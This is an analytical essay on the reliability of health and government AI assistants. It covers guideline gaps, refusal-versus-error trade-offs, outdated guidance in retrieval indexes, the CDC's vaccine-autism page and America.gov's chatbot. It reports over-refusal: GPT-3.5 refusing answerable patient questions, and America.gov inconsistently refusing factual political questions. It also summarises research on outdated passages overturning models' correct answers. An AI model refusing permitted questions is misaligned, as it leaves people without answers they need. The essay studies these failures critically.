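One recurring question in Google's Gemini app is whether a medicine is safe to take with a particular condition, according to *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026). The answer may be missing from both the guideline on the disease the medicine treats and the guideline on the patient's other condition.

Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues (2026), in *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions*, checked how often NICE guidelines address combinations of conditions. They read 56 guidelines and counted 4,256 possible pairings of a guideline's main condition with another. The guidelines mentioned 30% of the pairings within one organ system (120 of 397) but only 7% across systems (259 of 3,859). None had a section on adapting care for people with several long-term conditions, although more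 than half of people over 65 in the UK have more than one.

Many of the missing pairings probably don't matter, and Pretorius and colleagues don't expect every guideline to cover them all. But an assistant may not detect when one does matter. Suppose a patient has a severely irregular heartbeat and advanced cancer, and the assistant finds and repeats a passage recommending a pacemaker. Pretorius and colleagues point out that a pacemaker may be a poor choice for someone with little time left. Telling the assistant to decline when it finds nothing relevant won't help here, because the passage is relevant to the patient's heart condition.

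Pretorius and colleagues looked at 60 common long-term conditions and found no specific NICE guideline for 20 of them, including HIV and Addison's disease. That count overstates the gap, because some of the 20 are broad headings. For example, NICE has no guideline on anxiety as a whole, but it has guidelines on generalized anxiety and social anxiety.

Companies also have a legal reason to avoid questions about a patient's own combination of illnesses. In the European Union, a chatbot that gives patient-specific medical advice is more likely to count as a medical device, and *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) warns that even small design decisions can make this classification more likely. General answers make regulation easier, but patients then have to combine the answers about each illness themselves.

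### Costs and daily life

Guidelines often leave out what patients most want to know. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* compared patients' priority questions with the recommendations of EULAR, the European rheumatology association. The recommendations left 40% to 55% of the questions unaddressed. Coverage was worst on family planning, emotional concerns and the effect of illness on daily life, where the recommendations fully answered no questions. The paper reasonably says this is not a failing, since EULAR writes the recommendations to guide treatment.

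Patients deciding on a treatment may also ask how likely it is to help. Tseng, Brar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*, looked for this kind of information in 2,509 recommendations from Canadian guidelines. Two-thirds mentioned no health outcome, and fewer than 1% gave a measure of cost-effectiveness or the number of patients a doctor would have to treat for one to benefit. Tolmachev and colleagues found that 5.8% of health questions to Copilot are about insurance, benefits or finding care, but clinical guidelines don't list which local doctors accept a patient's insurance.

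A library can add leaflets and other material for patients. The library for one German chatbot combined national breast cancer guidelines with patient information. *Evaluating a Chatbot as a Companion for Patients With Breast Cancer* tested the chatbot on 104 questions from a patients' group, many of them about hormone treatment and side effects. Most ratings were positive, but 20 answers were incomplete and six were potentially harmful. These results alone can't show whether the library lacked the information or the model failed to use it.

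### Country and language

NICE writes guidelines for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, so even a British library built on them would not cover Scotland. Canada has no central guideline body. The guidelines in Tseng and colleagues' review came from 11 organizations, which graded their evidence in different ways. Anyone building a Canadian library would have to choose among these organizations and explain their grades to patients.

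A chatbot can refuse a question because of language even when its library has the answer. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers, known as ASHAs, in Rajasthan, India. It answers in Hindi from government guidelines and training handbooks. An early version could not answer 76 of 197 common questions, mainly because the library had gaps, so the researchers added documents.

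In a pilot with 374 questions, the chatbot still replied "I don't know" 75 times. Most of these refusals came from errors in translation or speech transcription. In one case, the software translated "ASHA", the health workers' job title, as "hope". The researchers then gave the model both the Hindi question and its English translation. Three of the nine wrong answers in the pilot came from discrepancies in the government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses.

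### Sorting heart failure questions

An assistant's makers can decide in advance which questions it should answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026) sorted 109 questions that patients or caregivers might ask into three groups. The system would answer the 66 "answerable" questions, such as which tests diagnose heart failure, by quoting The Heart Hub, a Toronto patient education website. For another 17, such as which lifestyle changes help, it would give advice to see a professional before the quotation. It would refuse the other 26, which were outside the website's scope or too risky.

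GPT-3.5, an old model, then sorted the questions.

| Researchers' category | GPT-3.5 chose to answer | Chose to answer with caution | Chose to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer (66) | 43 | 15 | 8 |
| Answer with caution (17) | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Refuse (26) | 0 | 0 | 26 |

The model refused every question it should have, but it also refused 12 of the other 83. One was whether to take ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug, with food, and another was what to do about dizziness while taking them. Patients need answers to both questions, and the website had them.

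The perfect score on the 26 is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-3.5 had generated both the questions, from the website's pages, and their original categories, which two researchers then reviewed. No patients took part, and the system had trouble with abbreviations that real patients use, such as "HF".

The refusal category also combines questions that need different replies. It includes situations that call for immediate medical help, but the standard reply is an apology, an invitation to try another question and a suggestion to consult a professional. Someone who suddenly can't breathe needs to be told to call an ambulance. The category also includes a question about which drugs doctors currently recommend for heart failure, which a clinical guideline could answer in general terms.

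Zhang and colleagues see the system as a first step toward an after-hours chatbot for patients who can message nurses only during the working day. If the chatbot refused to answer a question at 2 a.m., the patient would have to wait hours for a nurse. Tolmachev and colleagues found that questions about symptoms make up a larger share of Copilot's health conversations at night.

### Questions that no study has answered

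Vetted sources sometimes have no answer because nobody has done the research. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) tested five systems on 50 questions that doctors had asked or that resembled theirs. Each question compared two treatments. One asked which sleep apnea patients are less likely to develop depression, those who have surgery or those who take weight-loss drugs. Reviewers searched the literature and found no obvious match for 23 of the 50 questions.

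One of the systems, ChatRWD, can run a new study. It turns the question into a study design, selects suitable patients from the records of 63 million Americans, and compares the outcomes of those who had each treatment. The others were OpenEvidence, which retrieves published papers, and three general models from early 2024 without retrieval. Nine physicians judged whether each answer was relevant and backed by evidence.

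| System | All 50 questions | 27 with published research | 23 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatRWD | 58% | 52% | 65% |
| OpenEvidence | 24% | 37% | 9% |
| General models | 2–10% | not compared here | 0–9% |

The results favor ChatRWD for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Many of the researchers worked for its maker, Atropos Health, and the study included only questions that ChatRWD could potentially answer. The physicians also knew which system had written each answer. But on questions with published research, they judged 48% of OpenEvidence's answers good enough to act on, compared with 37% of ChatRWD's.

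Patient records are also weaker evidence than a trial. Doctors may give one drug to sicker patients, which would make that drug look worse than it is. ChatRWD also made cruder mistakes, such as counting antibiotics as migraine medicines.

Even so, the 23 questions show a limit on what the open web can add. A live search can find a charity's page on a rare disease that NICE doesn't cover, but it can't answer a question that nobody has studied. When the research doesn't exist, the honest answer is that doctors don't know. That is more useful to a patient than "no relevant guidelines were found", because the patient can stop searching and discuss the uncertainty with a doctor. An assistant has to search well beyond its own library to give that answer reliably.

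### When refusing does less harm

Suppose people ask 1,000 questions. A closed library covers 700 of them, and the assistant answers 95% of those correctly. That makes 665 right answers, 35 wrong ones and 300 refusals. An open model answers all 1,000 and gets 880 (88%) right and 120 wrong.

The library prevents 85 wrong answers at the price of 300 refusals. If a refusal costs the user 1 unit of harm and a wrong answer costs *r* units, the library does less harm when

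35*r* + 300 < 120*r*, so *r* > 300/85 ≈ 3.5.

This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the open model were right 94% of the time, the library would be the better choice only if a wrong answer were at least 12 times as bad as a refusal. If the library covered 900 questions at the same accuracy, the threshold would fall to about 1.3. Adding documents can therefore strengthen the case for a closed library more than a small gain in accuracy would.

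The value of *r* depends on the question, so it would make more sense to set a rule for each kind of question than one for the whole assistant. A wrong dose of a blood thinner could be hundreds of times worse than being told to ring a pharmacist. A wrong answer about a clinic's opening hours wastes a trip, which is perhaps twice as bad as no answer. In an emergency, refusing may be as dangerous as answering wrongly. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) argues for a stricter rule for clinical tools, which is to abstain unless the retrieved evidence is specific enough.

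### Using the open web as a fallback

The assistant could also answer from the library when it can and search the open web for the rest, labeling the answers that come from the open web. The 300 uncovered questions are probably harder than average. Suppose the open model gets 56 of the 700 covered questions wrong and 64 of the other 300, for the same total of 120 errors as before.

| Design | Right | Wrong | Refused |
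|---|---|---|---|
| Library only | 665 | 35 | 300 |
| Open model only | 880 | 120 | 0 |
| Library, then open web | 901 | 99 | 0 |

In this example, the combined design beats the open model outright. Compared with refusing, the fallback gives 236 more people a right answer and 64 more a wrong one, so refusing is better only if a wrong answer is more than about 4.7 times as harmful as no answer (300/64).

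The combination depends on the assistant detecting when its library has failed. It would never have searched the web for the patient with cancer and an irregular heartbeat, because the library seemed to have an answer. The assistant is also likely to turn to the web when the library does contain the answer, because a search can miss a relevant passage. Kim and colleagues' search found nothing relevant for 31% of questions. The assistant should probably reword the question and search the library again before turning to the web.

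The label also has to change what people do, and a small note under the answer may not, especially if the assistant carries an official logo. Putting the warning first, as Zhang and colleagues do, at least means that people who read only the opening lines will see it. The warning should also be specific. Users learn much more from "NICE has no guidance on this combination, and this answer comes from a charity's website" than from "AI can make mistakes".

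### Referring people to a human

Some people in GOV.UK Chat's pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. The Government Digital Service is working on a way to transfer users to a department's support staff within the same chat. That would suit questions that depend on someone's own tax record, because no published page contains that information.

ASHABot shows how hard this is to staff. After the pilot, 20 health workers used it for 107 days and sent 1,612 clinical questions. It replied "I don't know" to 264 and forwarded them to 15 nurse-midwives, the kind of staff who supervise ASHAs. At least three had to agree before the chatbot sent an answer, but each question got only 2.3 responses on average. They agreed on just 19 questions, or 7%, and those answers took 59 hours on average. The nurse-midwives sent no responses after 5 p.m.

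The nurse-midwives answered forwarded questions on top of their normal work, and some worried about being held accountable for their answers. Paid staff with a rota would surely be faster, but their cost would grow with every gap in the library. Referral also takes away some privacy. The health workers liked being able to ask the chatbot things they were embarrassed to ask a supervisor, but when a spoken question was forwarded, the nurse-midwives received the original recording.

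### Where people go after a refusal

Ramjee and colleagues report that the health workers had typically found answers elsewhere by the time the nurse-midwives replied. They don't report where the workers looked or whether what they found was right. The workers were also trained and had colleagues to ask, so patients may behave differently. But in the JUSTICE survey, people who used chatbots for legal disputes drew on 3.7 sources of help on average, which suggests that many members of the public would keep looking too.

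This affects the comparison above, which assumes that people stop looking after a refusal. Suppose 200 of the 300 people who get no answer from the library ask an ordinary chatbot the same question, and it makes errors at the rate assumed for the fallback. About 43 of them will get a wrong answer, without a label explaining that official guidance didn't cover the question. The refusals will then have prevented 21 wrong answers instead of 64.

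The calculation leaves out one benefit of refusing to answer. The health workers trusted ASHABot partly because it told them when it didn't have an answer. That trust is useful if the chatbot's other answers are good, but it could also make people less likely to check them.

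## How vetted guidance goes out of date

Doctors used to prescribe beta blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Official bodies have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice, as Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger note in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026). A patient who asks an assistant about it could still get the old advice, for any of four reasons. The guideline committee may not have acted on the new trials yet. It may have updated its advice, but the new page may be missing from the assistant's index. The index may contain both pages, but the search may return the old one. Or the search may return the new page, but the model may still answer from what it learned in training.

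### How long recommendations last

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) assessed 17 guidelines that a US government agency still had in circulation. Seven needed a major update, six a minor one, and three were clearly still valid. At 3.6 years, 90% of the guidelines were still valid, but by 5.8 years about half were out of date.

Some recommendations in a guideline go out of date sooner than others. In *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines*, Hellbrecht, Könsgen and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which 20% of individual recommendations were out of date within three years.

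Guidance on fast-moving subjects goes out of date much faster. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 NICE recommendations from the pandemic, when staff searched for new evidence every week. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE changed or withdrew it. For recommendations about drugs, the median was 335 days, compared with 775 for other treatments such as breathing support. Some changes only clarified wording or fixed links, so the medical content often lasted longer than these figures.

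### What a review schedule misses

If 80% of recommendations are still valid after three years and they lapse at a constant rate, about 7% lapse each year (0.8 to the power of 1/3 is 0.928). Suppose the keepers of a library check everything every *T* years and correct whatever has lapsed. The average share out of date is then

1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*), where λ = −ln(0.8)/3 ≈ 0.074.

| Time between reviews | Out of date just before a review | Out of date on average |
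|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 31% | 16.5% |
| 3 years | 20% | 10.4% |
| 1 year | 7% | 3.6% |

The constant rate is a simplification. The share of American guidelines still valid fell from 90% to about 50% in just over two years, much faster than before. If recommendations age the same way, the figure for five-year reviews is too low. The rate also depends on the subject. At the 335-day median for COVID-19 drug recommendations, even yearly reviews would leave about 30% out of date on average.

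These figures assume that the assistant gets each correction immediately. If its makers copy corrections six months late, the average for a library with yearly reviews rises from 3.6% to 7.1%. With five-year reviews, it rises only from 16.5% to 19.5%. Frequent reviews are therefore of limited use unless the makers also refresh the index often.

No one seems to have published measurements of how long assistants take to pick up revised guidance. Lewis and colleagues' NICE prototype would miss every revision since July 2025 until someone downloaded the guidelines again.

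### From a trial to a patient's page

For new drugs, much of the delay comes before any guidance exists to copy. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* (Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues, 2025) traced 22 treatments that German cancer guidelines had newly recommended. Recommendations based on large, late-stage trials came an average of 1.7 years after the trial was published, and those based on earlier-stage trials took an average of three years. One took almost 12 years, though a few came out before the trial results did. The true delays are probably longer, because the study leaves out treatments still waiting for a recommendation.

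During those years, a patient can't learn from a library of guidelines how the new drug compares with the old ones. An assistant on the open web can find the trial and the regulator's approval, but approvals don't always last. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. The European Association of Urology recommended considering it in its 2024 guideline, but removed its recommendations in 2025, after the withdrawal of the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. An assistant that relies on the 2024 guideline could delay a patient's switch to a better treatment.

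Patients often wait longer than doctors for guidance they can read. Hellbrecht and colleagues examined 49 German guidelines rewritten for patients and found that the median patient version came out 7.5 months after the clinicians' guideline and 36 months after the literature search behind it. If a fifth of recommendations lapse within three years of the search, about a fifth of those in a typical patient version are out of date on the day it appears. An assistant could use the clinicians' guideline in the meantime, but it would then have to rewrite the guideline for patients itself.

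### Old copies in the index

Adding a new page to an index doesn't remove the old one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a policy whose limit changes from 30 days to 60. The two versions are otherwise almost identical, so a search by meaning gives them nearly the same score and can easily rank the old one first.

Ahmed and colleagues tested how an outdated passage affects a model that would otherwise answer correctly. They collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules, including 87 in medicine and 100 in law. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended a 40-year-old doctrine that judges should generally defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Someone challenging an agency's decision today could read an old explanation of the doctrine and give up a good argument.

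The researchers re-asked each model the questions it had answered correctly on its own, this time with one outdated passage. On medical questions, the passage overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, an outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

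This is a serious problem for closed libraries, which depend on such instructions. The instructions keep the model from adding its own mistakes, but also from correcting the library's. The test was harsh, because each passage was a single sentence stating the old recommendation, with no newer passage beside it. A real page might include a date or a warning that helps.

Ordinary retrieval also does badly when the index contains both old and new versions. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 547 questions about 355 dated versions of five UK Acts of Parliament. Ordinary retrieval answered 21% to 26% correctly, depending on the model. The researchers' own system, which labels each passage with its version and records what changed between versions, answered 68% to 75% correctly. A tenant would face errors far less often, because the researchers designed most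 of the questions to test whether a system could tell versions apart.

Most tenants would need only the current law, but a dispute can depend on the law in force when the tenant moved out, so a legal library may need to keep old versions and label them clearly.

### When the model has the new guidance

A model given updated guidance may still apply only part of it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the revisions and gave clinically correct advice for 91.6%, but fully applied only 77.9%. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognized 90.8% and fully applied 58.5%.

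Only 5.9% of the small model's answers kept outdated content. More often, its answers left out a condition or misstated which patients the advice covered or how strong it was. These errors resemble the omissions that clinicians found in the NICE system's answers. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the small model's answers and judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong.

Telling the small model to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but made no clear difference to how often it applied a revision in full. The old recommendation was in the model's input throughout, so the remaining outdated advice could have come from there or from training. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that training rarely overrides an up-to-date passage completely, since their models followed one in 97% to 100% of trials. Deleting old passages would therefore probably help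 more than trying to change what the model learned in training.

### Research abstracts that disagree

Assistants that read research papers face a related problem, because the papers often disagree. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Contradictions in Context* using six standard questions, such as how to use a medicine and whether it has side effects, for each of 1,476 medicines. The study involved no patients, and its questions and reference answers came from consumer leaflets on the website of Australia's medicines regulator.

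For each question, the researchers collected up to 20 PubMed abstracts, spread across 1975 to 2025. They gave each model five, chosen in one of three ways: those most similar to the question, those that contradicted the other abstracts least, or those that contradicted them most. A separate model estimated the contradictions by comparing sentences. The table shows how much the answers' wording overlapped with the leaflets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

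| Model | Most similar | Least contradictory | Most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 3 (270M) | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.118 | 0.114 |

The paper reports that scores fell by an average of 18.2% between the most similar and the most contradictory abstracts, but its table shows a fall of about 13%. Scores fell about three-quarters as much with the least contradictory abstracts, so contradiction can't explain most of the fall. Those abstracts were probably less relevant to the question.

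The experiment is even weaker evidence about age. The ranking for the "most similar" group gave newer abstracts a bonus, so the groups differed in age, relevance and contradiction at once. Word overlap is also as poor a measure of accuracy here as it was in the Yahoo Answers comparison, and all five models are weak by current standards.

Newer abstracts were more likely to contradict others. Around half or more of those published since 2010 had high contradiction scores. An assistant that filtered out abstracts for disagreeing with the rest would therefore tend to lose recent ones, including any that had overturned the old advice.

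### Fast searches and old pages

A live search could have found *Loper Bright* on the day of the decision, long before most institutions rewrote their guides. But the web also holds 40 years of accurate explanations of the old doctrine, and nobody is responsible for taking them down.

Official publishers leave old pages up too. The American agency still had 17 guidelines in circulation when its follow-up report, AHRQ (2002), advised withdrawing almost half of them. *Finding a needle in a haystack* searched for guidelines on the psychological and social care of cancer patients, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that it had not been updated in ten years. A search engine could still return any of these guidelines to a patient.

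*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether searching helps models answer questions about guidelines that have changed. The researchers wrote 721 multiple-choice questions that each offered both the current recommendation and an older one. GPT-5 chose the current one 79.7% of the time without searching, 85.3% with one set of search tools and 76.6% with another. In one failure, the model found the correct guideline, then ran a web search that brought in other documents and got the answer wrong. The researchers attribute the error to the conflicting sources.

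Guan and colleagues also found that models were less accurate about newer guidelines, with a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop at the end of training. They suggest that new guidance appears less often than old guidance in training text. So even a newly trained model may need to look up changes from the previous year.

The open web is probably the better source just after a rule changes, and a vetted library is probably better later if its keepers remove old pages. A neglected library may be worse than either, because the model gets only the old rule and an instruction to follow it.

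### Keeping an index current

The simplest remedy is to date every passage and favor newer ones. *NuggetIndex* (2026) gives a common formula for this:

new score = old score × e^(−λ × age).

Suppose the decay rate λ is 0.05 per year. The score of a six-year-old page on a repealed rule drops from 0.84 to 0.62, while that of a one-year-old page on the new rule drops only from 0.80 to 0.76, so the new page now ranks first. But a 20-year-old page on a law that is still in force drops from 0.90 to 0.33. It would rank below a barely relevant blog post from last year, which drops from 0.40 to 0.38.

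In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, a re-ranker that considered dates reduced errors from outdated passages by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make the results worse. *TimelyRAG* (2026) points out that regulations often state when they take effect, while other documents may have no such convention. A health page may show only the date of its last edit, even if that edit just corrected a typo.

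Models handle outdated advice much better when they are told when it stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old passage with two question dates, one before the advice changed and one after. With dates alone, the models adjusted only modestly. When the researchers added the advice's expiry date, the larger Qwen model switched answers correctly in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A withdrawal notice can supply that date, but someone at the institution has to write one for every change, even to a single sentence in a long guideline.

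The assistant's makers also have to receive the notice. An update feed, a list of changed and withdrawn pages that software can read, lets them replace passages within hours. A license can require the publisher to provide one, but for free public pages the makers may have to keep checking for changes themselves. Indexing the changes can take little computing. Stuhlmann and colleagues' system used fewer than 6,000 tokens of AI processing to index each new version of a document, while a general-purpose method used at least 135,000. Retesting the assistant after each change probably costs more than indexing, because people have to check some of the answers.

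None of this helps if the institution hasn't revised its guidance. Some now publish "living" guidelines, which they revise one recommendation at a time as evidence appears. NICE published updates to its COVID-19 guidelines an average of 29 days after deciding on them. But much of the monitoring of evidence leads to no change. *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?* looked at 44 topics in Australia's stroke guidelines, which moved to continual updating in 2017. Reviewers added new studies for 40 of the topics, but these had changed the recommendations for only eight, with revisions under way for another six.

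That monitoring requires permanent staff. *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension in Pregnancy Guideline 2023* says that the guideline group expected to need updates on some questions within two years but lacked the sustained funding for a living guideline. *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?* recommends prioritizing conditions that cause a lot of illness and whose evidence changes quickly. The people who maintain an assistant's library could do the same, checking advice on new drugs every week and advice on rehabilitation once a year.

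## Who should decide which institutions count as trusted

An assistant that copies every official revision within hours will stay mostly up to date, but it will copy bad revisions just as quickly. On November 19, 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. The old page said that studies had found no connection. Axios reported that the new page calls the conclusion that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" because, according to the page, researchers haven't ruled out a link and health authorities have ignored studies that support one. In fact, decades of research have found no link.

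An assistant that repeats the CDC's new page exactly is faithful to an official source and cites a real government website, but it contradicts most medical bodies. The case for a closed library depends on someone having picked the right institutions, and almost anyone would have picked the CDC. The National Academy of Medicine's principles, for example, let platforms presume that government agencies are credible, at least at first.

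### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The CDC is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose communications director, Andrew Nixon, called the change a "common-sense update". He argued that studies had not definitively ruled out an association, according to CBS News. No study can rule out an effect of every size, so his argument is hard to refute if taken literally. If an enormous study found the same rate of autism in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, with a margin of error of 5% either way, it would rule out a 20% increase in risk but not a 3% increase. A larger study with a 1% margin still couldn't rule out an increase of 0.5%. The same standard would prevent the CDC from telling parents that any food doesn't cause autism.

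How the CDC made the change is at least as worrying as the wording. Axios, citing The Washington Post, reported that nobody had consulted the agency's career scientists. Nixon did not answer questions about who was involved. Gounder writes in *What the CDC’s Vaccine Language Shift Reveals About Pseudoscience* that Peter McCullough, whose foundation had published a report on the subject the month before, claimed credit for the change. McCullough may be exaggerating, and HHS did not respond to a request for comment. NICE, by comparison, consults on a draft and publishes its reasons.

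The page also contradicts itself, because it keeps the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" alongside the new text. The heading is followed by an asterisk, and a note further down attributes its presence to an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, who is Senator Bill Cassidy. IFLScience reported that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised during his confirmation not to alter the CDC's language on autism and vaccines, in order to win Cassidy's vote. Software that splits the page into passages could send a model the heading without the note, or the new text without the heading, so two assistants could give opposite answers while both citing the page correctly.

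The American Academy of Pediatrics accused the CDC of wasting government resources to amplify false claims. A former CDC researcher concluded that the agency "cannot currently be trusted as a scientific voice", according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *CDC webpage update includes false autism claims, fueling confusion*. Leading autism organizations also condemned the CDC's updated webpage, KFF Health News reported. But excluding the CDC entirely from a library of trusted sources would also exclude a lot of good material. One researcher told The Transmitter that most of the agency's other information on autism was accurate and helpful.

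The wording of an official page matters because many people haven't made up their minds. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) reports that 63% of adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism, but most people were uncertain about it. Crediting a false claim to a trusted body may also help it spread. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) cites research in which people were more willing to share false claims when they were credited to authoritative sources.

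### How ChatGPT answers questions about the measles vaccine

An assistant that isn't confined to the CDC's pages can contradict them. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test by a behavioral economics center at the University of Pennsylvania. ChatGPT cited the CDC's recommendation of two doses, the first at 12 to 15 months and the second at 4 to 6 years. But when asked about autism, it departed from the CDC and answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine doesn't cause it.

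The testers also pushed ChatGPT to help them avoid vaccination. When they asked what to tell a doctor to support not vaccinating a child, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence behind each concern, much as a sensible pediatrician might have done.

The test was small, gives no error rate, and can't show why ChatGPT departed from the CDC's guidance. The model may have compared that guidance with other medical bodies' advice, or it may have repeated what most of its training text says. The second explanation would be less reassuring, because a model that leaves out a bad revision for that reason will probably leave out some good ones too.

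Assistants have already changed how they treat official bodies. In *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources*, Washington and Yilma put the same 11 false claims to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024. At first, ChatGPT named agencies such as the CDC only for questions about COVID-19 or vaccines, and it described the use of ivermectin against COVID-19 as still under debate. By 2024 it named institutions on more topics and called more of the claims false. Gemini went from naming institutions for most questions to offering general links for some. Only one person asked the questions, so chance may explain part of these changes. But a user reading a single answer could not have known that the chatbot's treatment of official sources had changed.

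### America.gov

The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for the public, on September 29, 2026. It draws on about 29,000 government websites and links to its sources (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). A White House design team built it, and the General Services Administration runs it. It uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. From 2027, it should also let people apply for services such as Medicare and passports (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*).

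The site promises "simple answers only from official government sources." Gounder points out that for health questions, these include agencies that Kennedy runs, such as the CDC. On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a conference that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country." He also predicted that officials who tell Americans to defer to experts would never dominate them again. But people who rely on a chatbot that answers only from official sources are also deferring to whoever controls those sources.

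Gounder's 37 questions covered autism, vaccines and other topics, and the chatbot got some right and some wrong. A chatbot like this can give a wrong answer by misreading a good page or by accurately repeating a bad one. The GSA can fix misreadings, but only the agency that wrote a bad page can correct it. A tester has to open the cited pages to tell which kind of error occurred.

At least one health answer from America.gov contradicted the president. Trump had claimed in August that the United States required 72 "jabs" for children. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) reports that, according to America.gov, the country doesn't require 72 shots and the CDC issues guidance to clinicians.

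The chatbot's answers on politics drew more attention. Associated Press reporters asked it whether Trump could serve a third term, according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). The chatbot replied that the 22nd Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice and that Trump had already been elected twice, but added that this wasn't legal advice. It also told reporters that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Lotz (2026) found in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that the chatbot then began refusing some of these questions, though not consistently.

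| When | What reporters saw | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, morning | Answers that contradict Trump on the 2020 election and grocery prices | ABC News, Legum |
| During Trump's launch speech | Refusals of "political questions" about the election, his impeachments and his convictions | ABC News |
| That afternoon | A refusal to answer the question about grocery prices | Legum |
| That evening | Answers to questions of this kind again | Legum |
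| September 30, morning | Refusals for some users and "Biden" for others | Lotz |
| September 30, by late afternoon | Answers for Lotz again, similar to those at launch | Lotz |

Even on September 30, the US government's new AI chatbot cited the Bureau of Labor Statistics in rejecting Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

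Someone at the White House may have ordered the refusals, but the pattern has other possible explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that some factual questions may fall close to the model's threshold for "too political", so it answers or refuses partly by chance. Gemini and Grok may treat such questions differently. America.gov can also store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could be the cause, but said the guardrails could also be steering answers toward what the president or his party wants. The GSA did not immediately answer questions about its guardrails, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

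The episode is some evidence for relying on official sources, because government statisticians had published the figures that the chatbot used to contradict the president's claims. But a government that controls the chatbot can also change which questions it answers, and the public would find this harder to detect than an edited page. Journalists could compare the CDC's old and new wording within a day, but they still couldn't tell whether anyone had changed America.gov's instructions.

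### The Munich rulings on Google and the German health ministry

A private company can also give official information special treatment. In November 2020, under an agreement with Germany's health ministry, Google began showing material from the ministry's portal, gesund.bund.de, in prominent boxes when people searched for diseases. NetDoktor, a private health site that depends on advertising, went to court. On February 10, 2021, a regional court in Munich provisionally banned the arrangement in two rulings, one against Google and one against the German government.

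The court held that running a health portal is an economic activity, so competition law applied to the ministry as well as to Google. The agreement gave the ministry the most visible place on the page, which private portals could not obtain, and they could lose readers and advertising income as a result. The judges accepted that better health information has benefits, but did not think these outweighed the harm of pushing out reputable private portals and reducing the diversity of media and opinion.

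The court did not find that the ministry's information was poor or that Google must rank every site equally. Its rulings were also interim and concerned search results, so they don't settle what an AI assistant may do. But the same concern is stronger with an AI assistant, because its users have less need to open any website.

The court objected to an agreement between a ministry and a company, so a company that chose on its own to favor official pages might avoid that objection, though the law on dominant companies could still apply. Competition law would then have left the decision to the company alone.

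### Six possible deciders

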